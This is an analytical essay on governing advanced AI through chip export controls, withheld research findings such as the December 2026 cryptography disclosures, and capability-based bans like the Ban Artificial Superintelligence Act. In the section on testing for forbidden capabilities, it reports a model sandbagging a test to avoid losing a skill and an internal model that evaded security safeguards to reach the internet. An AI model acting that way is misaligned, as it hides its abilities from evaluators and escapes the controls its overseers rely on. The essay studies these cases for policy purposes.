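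Companies' spending suggests that compute still matters a lot. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI knows its own unpublished algorithms, so it probably wouldn't spend so much if it had found a way to do without the chips. But this spending reflects its current methods and doesn't show how much compute an undiscovered method would need.

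### Compute outside the training run

Both laws count the compute that developers use in training, but models can also give better answers if they use more compute when they run. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some mathematics and science tests by as much as if they had been trained with about ten times the compute. A developer could therefore keep a model below the threshold and make up some of the difference when the model runs. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

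Aguirre proposes capping compute for both training and operation, which would need continuous monitoring of data centres. Chip controls remain more effective than training thresholds under this change, because running a model also takes chips.

Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls this a growing focus for the industry, and the new American export rule accounts for it by counting linked data centres together. Spreading the work out does not reduce the number of chips, but it makes them harder to find. Epoch says that sites below 100 megawatts are the hardest to locate, so a country that wanted to hide a training run might use many of them, though the chips would communicate more slowly.

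### China's shortage of chips

The best evidence that outsiders can deny compute comes from China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip has about half the computing performance of an H100.

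The immediate cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced that year, it would reach only about 11%. American rules also restrict sales of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Epoch does not expect China to have its own until after 2030. The strongest chokepoints may therefore be the equipment and components used to make AI chips.

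Meanwhile the leaders are still building data centers. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November 2026 the largest site by power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946. Each could use more electricity than the city of San Diego does on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft plans a site more than twice as large by 2028. Nobody could hide projects this large, which helps a regulator as long as developers still need them.

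### How much time the controls might buy

A chokepoint that lasts only a few years might still be worth using. The Horinger site has about one-fourteenth of the compute of Colossus 2. A developer there who started with the leader's algorithms would have to make them fourteen times as efficient to train the same model in the same time. That would take about 2.4 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 14 months if it increased tenfold every year. New chips would shorten the wait, and less access to the leader's methods would lengthen it.

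The actual lead seems to have been shorter. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, estimates that American companies were three to six months ahead and that recent restrictions have extended their lead to nine months. Parekh thinks China stayed close by using smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, all of which the American government and companies moved to block in November. If this is right, the controls had many gaps and may only now be starting to have their full effect.

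The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for closing the gaps in chip export controls. It calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Actual sales were far smaller, partly because China held them back. How long the controls last also depends on the officials in charge. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export control bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

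Delaying Chinese developers by a year is valuable only if somebody uses the year well. It might allow for safety research or an agreement, but American companies might spend it racing one another. Export controls do not slow those companies and may even leave them more chips. If an American company is the most likely to build superintelligence first, denying chips to China affects who builds it first much more than whether anyone builds it.

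### The case that compute is the wrong target

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises policymakers for concentrating on the visible parts of the industry, such as chips and models. The paper is about economic competition, but its objection also applies to safety. Regulators can easily treat training compute as if it were the danger because they can measure it, but it is an increasingly poor guide to what they want to know, which is what an AI system can do.

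Controls also encourage rivals to do without the controlled item. Rhodium Group says China is concentrating on cheap, widely used models, largely because of American export controls. IFP, an American think tank, credits DeepSeek with matching the efficiency of its American competitors. If scarcity leads Chinese researchers to better algorithms and they publish them, developers everywhere will need fewer chips, and the controls will have helped weaken the chokepoint they rely on. This effect is hard to test, because American companies also have strong reasons to save compute.

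Hardware substitution is slower but has begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips but can train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

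These objections show that compute controls are insufficient, which few of their supporters deny. They make a weaker case for abandoning the controls, because the alternatives also have serious problems. Restricting algorithms would mean keeping research secret, and restricting what a system can do would require someone to test its capabilities, perhaps after it already exists.

### Chips and uranium

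Good chips today are like high-grade uranium ore in 1945: scarce, supplied mostly by a small group of friendly countries, and sought by a determined rival that is looking for ways around the shortage. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system, where Nvidia links 72, much as the Soviet Union worked with poor ore. Stockpiles also help Huawei, as captured German uranium helped the Soviets. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 use foreign memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled.

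The CIA's mistake about Soviet uranium is a warning for anyone forecasting how long the chip shortage will last. Epoch's forecast is more careful than the CIA's, since it treats stockpiles, smuggling and each known source of memory separately. But it estimates only how many chips Huawei can make, not what Chinese developers can do with them. Even an accurate forecast would be little comfort if someone found a way to train dangerous AI with a hundredth as many chips.

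The comparison fails here because physicists had a theory of why a bomb needed uranium, but no comparable theory gives the least compute that superintelligence would need. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that the minimum for human-level intelligence is far below what today's data centres use, though not how to reach it. Compute is indispensable to every method that has worked so far, as A is in the example with letters, but nobody can yet rule out a pathway that needs very little of it.

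Like the Soviet shortage of uranium, a shortage of chips may do more to limit the scale of a program than to prevent its first success. A developer who found a way to train a superintelligent system with few chips would still need a great many to run millions of copies, so a shortage could limit how widely the system spread and how fast it acted. Those limits would help against many of the dangers people fear from AI, but much less if a few copies could do irreversible harm or obtain more chips for themselves.

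## Withholding AI research findings

Controls on chips don't stop a better training method or a dangerous discovery from spreading. To prevent that, whoever makes the discovery has to withhold it. The leading AI companies already withhold much of what they learn, but often for business reasons.

A company may withhold a finding to stop rivals from using it or to stop people from doing harm with it. Outsiders often can't tell which, because they see only that no paper appears. Both reasons may also apply to the same finding. A method that made training ten times cheaper would be worth a lot of money and would also let many more people train a dangerous model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to describe the model's size, data or training method, citing both competition and safety.

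When a company withholds a finding, the best evidence of its motive is whether it gives anything up. A company worried about harm should be willing to tell the people who could defend against it, and perhaps to leave the discovery out of its own products. But caution can also be good for business. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and had to persuade investors that they were growing and governments that their models were safe. Announcing that a model is too capable for general release may help persuade both groups.

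### Publication since GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the weights of the larger versions, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this a staged release, after the computer security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. That August two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the model to show that anyone with bad intentions could have made one. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report that one of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, told them security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. OpenAI released the full model in November.

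The students' success is weak evidence that withholding research is futile, because OpenAI had already published the method and the students only had to repeat the training.

The leading companies have since become more secretive about their methods. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. The companies are much more willing to publish what their models discover in other fields, sometimes including cryptographic attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

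Commercial advantage would explain this pattern well, since rivals want training methods most. Safety could also explain it if superintelligence would come from better training methods, so the pattern alone does not establish the motive.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.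 Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

American officials had issued a first warning three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies endorsed the push. On 3 December NIST (2026), which sets American civilian cryptography standards, urged all organisations to speed up their move too and said it remained confident in its post-quantum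 standards.

Two unnamed people said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them.

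This is much better evidence of a safety motive than most corporate secrecy. The companies gave up the credit for a major discovery, at least for now, and stopped a line of research. But they did so under pressure from a powerful agency, and the announcement still advertised how capable their models are. The government's motives are mixed too, because the NSA also breaks codes. Seeing a new weakness first would give it time to exploit it before anyone repaired it.

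Even without technical details, the announcement was useful to anyone who wants to break codes. It confirmed that AI can find mathematical weaknesses in cryptography already in use, so a search is worth funding. Two companies succeeded, which suggests that success did not take extraordinary luck. The companies also ruled out the post-quantum standards, which narrowed the search. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outside experts soon published guesses about which algorithms were affected, partly by studying which ones the official guidance singled out. The companies kept their discovery dates secret, but Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused its research in October, which suggests that it had found something by then.

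Some of this was unavoidable, because a warning strong enough to make organisations replace their encryption will also interest attackers. Silence would have left everyone else unprepared. Rivals can also learn from silence, as Soviet physicists did when American papers on fission stopped appearing.

### How long a withheld finding stays private

How long a withheld finding stays private depends heavily on how many others could make the same discovery. Suppose each rival laboratory has a 10% chance of making it in any month. The finding then has about a 53% chance of staying private for six months if there is one rival, and about a 4% chance (0.9^30) if there are five working independently.

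The two companies' cryptographic findings are evidence that rediscovery can be quick, since both made them within what they call "recent months", but the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, neither company could have kept the finding from the other by staying silent. If they found different ones, the findings show little about how quickly a particular weakness is rediscovered, though they suggest that there may be more to find.

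The dates are clearer for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a standard logic problem. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic then posted its own and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. If that date is right, Anthropic did not get the idea from OpenAI's paper, and OpenAI could not have kept the result from its closest rival by withholding it.

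Both cases involve two companies with similar resources and similarly strong models, so they are poor evidence about what a weaker laboratory could do. They may also be unrepresentative, because people notice when two laboratories find the same thing but cannot count the unpublished findings that only one has made. The hypothesis was a famous target that many people would think of trying, whereas somebody has to think of a new training method before anyone can test it, and the tests can be expensive.

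For training methods, the best evidence of slow rediscovery comes from a test, reported by Epoch AI in October 2026, in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. This suggests that a company can keep a good training method from rivals who rely on AI alone, at least for a while. But the test covered only one method, its budget was small by the standards of a leading laboratory, and the models worked without the human experts a rival would have. A rival also may not need the same method if a different one works as well.

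Human researchers have sometimes been quick to reproduce results whose methods were withheld. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, with its training method, in January 2025. Those four months may overstate how fast somebody could rediscover a method whose existence was also secret, because DeepSeek's researchers knew that such a model was possible, and OpenAI suspected that they had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

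Companies also have to restrict the model that made a discovery, a problem Leo Szilard never faced. If a company withholds a finding but releases the model, a customer may be able to get the finding by asking for it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks. These safeguards protect the finding only until someone else builds an equally capable model. One of the people who spoke to Reuters cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind, while Parekh puts the American lead at up to nine months. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, by those figures a rival could repeat it sometime between January and July 2027. The secret might therefore get out before the two companies have finished replacing their own encryption, let alone before everyone else has.

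Theft could shorten the period further. According to Hatz, Ord infers from wartime spying that rivals would stay close behind an AI project even if it were as secure as the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave most safety research until just before the first powerful system is built, because the leading project would have too little time to do it.

### When publication helps defenders

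A finding that will not stay private may still be worth withholding if defenders can use the delay. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for deciding whether publishing research would do more to help people cause harm or help others prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It makes the most difference to people in the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. A paper without code mostly helps experts, while working code or trained weights help people with much less skill.

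They ask the same two questions about defenders. They also ask how many people would start working on a solution if they knew about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. The table applies the main parts of the framework to two of their examples and to the cryptography findings.

| | Ordinary software flaw | Uranium centrifuge design, 1960s | Cryptography findings, 2026 |
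|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often | A few capable states could | Probably, once they have comparable models |
| Is there a good defence? | Yes, a software update within weeks | No | Yes, post-quantum encryption |
| How fast can the defence spread? | Often automatically | Not applicable | Slowly, since every organisation must replace its own systems |
| Do defenders need the details? | Yes, to write the update | No, a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a bunker | Mostly not, though they would help in deciding what to replace first |

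By these criteria, it was reasonable to announce the danger in December and withhold the methods. Defenders could start moving to the new standards without knowing how the attacks worked, and attackers would have gained a lot from that knowledge. The attacks that Anthropic published in July threatened no system in use, so publishing them was a much easier decision.

The AI researchers who argued for openness in 2019 mostly borrowed their reasons from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think this was a mistake, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits that nobody can update. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is useful, and no software patch can replace it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework covers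 only effects on security, not the other benefits of open science.

They also think researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. Joliot-Curie used the argument in 1939, and if every group accepts it, all of them will publish. But a company that stays silent on principle may still achieve nothing, because one optimistic laboratory can end the secrecy, which is the unilateralist's curse again. The rule makes more sense when a company is proposing a policy to its rivals than when it is deciding alone.

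### Proposals to classify AI research

A law could bind every laboratory in a country. Mark and Scher examine a system in which American agencies could classify AI research, modelled on Restricted Data, the category for nuclear secrets. They think it would need a new statute, because no agency has the authority now and courts expect Congress to decide such important questions explicitly. The normal process for writing regulations could also take seven or eight months, because it includes two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and, between them, 30 to 60 days for public comment. A rival might rediscover the finding in that time, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the classifying agency from most of these steps.

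The First Amendment's protection of free speech is probably a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not a model's weights, because people do not use them to communicate. The weights may therefore be easier to control by law than the ideas behind them. Mark and Scher rely partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal court in California agreed that the source code was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

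Even after classifying a paper, the government would need a court order to stop its publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the strict test for banning publication in advance. A judge did block publication in the *Progressive* case, but that case concerned the hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power nobody disputed. Mark and Scher doubt that warnings about future AI would be enough to win such an order without hard evidence.

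The government would have a stronger case for blocking publication of a working attack on widely used encryption than of superintelligence research, because the harm is easier to demonstrate. Even so, officials have said that the December findings pose no immediate and widespread threat, and a publisher's lawyer would cite that statement in court. So far the government has not needed to go to court, because the companies agreed to its requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work and when. University researchers may be less cooperative, as they were when the NSA tried to restrict cryptography research in the 1970s.

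It would also be hard to decide which AI research to classify. Congress could define Restricted Data around a material that every nuclear bomb needed, but nobody can yet name an equivalent for superintelligence. A narrow definition might miss important findings, while a broad one could cover most of machine learning, including research on how to make AI safe. Cryptography research is easier to classify because officials can recognise an attack on a code.

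An American law would not bind laboratories abroad either. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a good argument against a long pause, but it is less persuasive against a short one if defenders use the head start it gives them.

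### The cost to outside scrutiny

When a company publishes an attack on a cryptographic scheme, others can check it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone can run the attack's code and see whether it recovers secret keys. Checking is harder when an attack only makes breaking a scheme somewhat faster. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

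Nobody outside a small group can do any of this with the December findings. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later the companies confirmed that they had found mathematical weaknesses. Both statements may be true, because a weakness does not always make a code practical to break, but the public cannot judge how serious these weaknesses are. Soghoian points out that even NIST's expression of confidence seems to refer to research Anthropic published in November, not to the secret findings.

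Soghoian fears that organisations will panic and replace their encryption too hastily, which could itself cause failures. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the first announcement. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and would lose access to the most important work in their field if they spoke. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk publicly, with NIST speaking for the government because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. Independent experts could then at least say how urgent the problem is without publishing a method.

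Secrecy also affects researchers. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers have been told they may lose access to their own work if the government classifies it. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so if the rules took effect, they would have to seek exemptions or give the most sensitive work only to Americans.

For AI research in general, the greatest loss from withholding findings may be that outsiders cannot see what companies are working on. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publication gives the public some view of a laboratory's projects, which people need to hold the laboratory to account. A regulator who wanted to pause dangerous research would first have to know about it. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, add that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. Countries that hide their most important results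 from each other will find it harder to agree on limits, because they cannot tell how far the others have progressed.

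## Pauses and bans that define dangerous AI by what it can do

A rule about chips or research papers depends on a guess about how someone will build dangerous AI. Lawmakers can try to avoid that guess by banning systems that can do certain things, however they were made. The Biological Weapons Convention also covers any production method, but it defines what it bans by intended use. People who want to ban superintelligence think a rule based on intent is not enough, because they fear that even well-meaning developers could lose control of it.

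A ban on superintelligence alone would apply only after somebody had built it, when it might be too late to enforce the ban. Most proposals therefore also restrict something that comes earlier. Choosing what to restrict requires some idea of how superintelligence will come about, so not knowing the production pathway remains part of the problem.

The best-known early proposal used an existing system as its limit. In March 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but no leading company did. A later statement, whose supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted both appeals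 in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms human thinking across most fields or tasks, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

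Small changes in this wording greatly affect which systems a ban covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short public summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already do that, but would find it much harder to argue that they outperform people at most tasks.

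The bill also bans systems that show any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the text lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside their own company. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

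The list of six precursors is a theory of the production pathway, since banning a trait as a precursor means believing that superintelligence is likely to come through it. Automated research is a plausible route, but the ability to deceive people seems more like a reason to fear a superintelligent system than a step towards building one. An undiscovered route might involve none of the six until very late. The ban on superintelligence itself would still apply, but there would be no early warning.

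The sponsors also resorted to a compute threshold for the part of the bill that would take effect first. Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once, and would resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, so it too becomes weaker as algorithms improve, but a company can tell before training whether the rule applies.

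### Whether the bill would ban existing AI

When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason points out that the bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Read literally, the bill might even cover a program that bluffs well at poker, since it can deceive humans.

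Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. He is right about the pause, because a program that reads X-rays needs far less than 10^25 operations. But his answer does not address the objection about precursors, which concerns a separate ban with no reported compute threshold. Sanders gave a better reply, though not directly to this objection, when he said it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they acknowledge they are losing control. On that view, the law should cover today's strongest models. But the sponsors would then be proposing to withdraw products that people already use, which is a much larger demand than forbidding a machine that does not exist yet.

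The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole idea because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. In 1974, Paul Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to give up two types of experiment for about seven months. By contrast, this bill would take away tools that people use every day, and part of it would be permanent.

The bill could be narrowed to cover only systems that have several traits together. Aguirre locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program has little generality and a chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy, so the bill would cover neither. This would exempt many more useful systems, but a company could get close to the limit on all three traits and then cross it with one modest change.

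The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill faces the same problem of definition. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

### Banning AI that builds better AI

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might get Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, where the term appears once, undefined.

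The argument for singling out self-improvement is that if each model makes the next one arrive sooner, capabilities could improve faster than people can test them or write rules for them. There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A ban on self-improvement would not stop human researchers from reaching superintelligence by themselves, but they would probably take longer.

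It is hard to say where self-improvement starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes a range of cases. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make calculations on chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build its own, without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. A law against all self-improvement would ban ordinary programming tools. If the law covered only the extreme case, a company could comply by keeping one person involved.

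He instead proposes that a company that trains a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. An inspector would only need to know when training finished and when staff started using the model for such research, and would not have to decide how much of a discovery was the model's own work. Someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to count, and which research was about capabilities rather than safety.

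### A draft treaty that also restricts research

A law in one country might only move the work elsewhere. In 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous AI research, while people keep access to current, safe uses of AI.

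The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to do 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use today. But if algorithms improved tenfold a year, the same chips could get the same result in about 18 days after two years of progress. Even at threefold a year, they would need about 200 days.

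The limits on research are meant to keep the compute limits meaningful for longer by preventing the development of more efficient methods. They cover work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways of training large models on scattered chips that inspectors could not find. They also cover unknown routes to superintelligence, because they restrict a direction of research without naming a technique. The MIRI team thought the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

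A rule this broad would be as hard to apply as a law classifying AI research. Work on making models more reliable, or on understanding how they work, may also show how to make them more capable. As with the Atomic Energy Act, officials would probably have to decide topic by topic what the rule covers, and they would need their own researchers who understood the forbidden work well enough to recognise it.

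To find out what researchers are working on, inspectors could place auditors inside laboratories, interview staff, read records of experiments and protect employees who reported violations. Intelligence agencies could look for experts who had stopped publishing or had moved to an unfamiliar employer, much as Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing. Large experiments need chips, so chip monitoring would catch some violations, but it would not catch a few people developing a theory on a whiteboard. Two governments that distrust each other would also be reluctant to let inspectors question their scientists about their ideas.

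Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require this of all leading AI companies. Such evaluators could see whether a company was breaking a waiting period. This is useful evidence that outsiders can observe AI research closely, but only research that the company admits exists.

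### Testing for a forbidden capability

A ban on a capability also needs a test that finds the capability before it does harm. Companies already test models for a level of ability set in advance, such as substantially helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level, although it had not confirmed this.

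That is a sensible rule for safeguards, which cost a company relatively little, but it would be much more drastic for prison sentences or bans. Prosecutors might be unable to act against many dangerous models if they had to prove that a model had a forbidden trait. If companies instead had to prove that a model lacked the trait, they might be unable to release anything, because failing to make a model do something doesn't prove that it can't. Another team with better instructions or tools might succeed a month later.

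Models can also score below their ability on a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems along with a document stating that its arithmetic skills would be removed if it scored above 50%. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The set-up was artificial and the document was easy to find, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in real testing. But a law against particular capabilities would also attach consequences for the model to a high score.

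Timing is another difficulty, because testers can examine a model only after somebody has trained at least part of it, and it may do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Testing only before public release would have come too late. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new leading model or using one internally.

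Regulators can set the trigger well below the dangerous level to leave a margin, but that margin gives them less time when progress speeds up. If models used to take six months to get from the trigger to the dangerous level, and the pace then doubles, as METR found it did for well-specified tasks, regulators will have three months.

Tests of automated research, a precursor capability, can disagree widely. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already accelerating research considerably. Yet in Epoch AI's October experiment, the models that had not seen a training method developed by humans came nowhere near matching it. A prosecutor could fairly cite the first result and a defence lawyer the second, even though both results describe models from the same year.

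In September 2025 a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed that the Energy Department run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. A public programme could give everyone the same test, but it would still require judgement. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, concedes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that disputes over blocking particular models are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products. But he would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than wait for models to cross a capability threshold. People who start with capabilities often end up relying on compute again because they can count it.

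### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also slow down without a law. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

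He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. The two measures put the company at some disadvantage, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham.

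The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland gives the following median delays:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
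| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The first figure is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research is assumed to continue. Its staff keep working, its chips run other experiments, and existing models keep helping. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. If that model would have made research 6% faster, a number chosen only for illustration, having it 42 days late would set progress back by about two and a half days.

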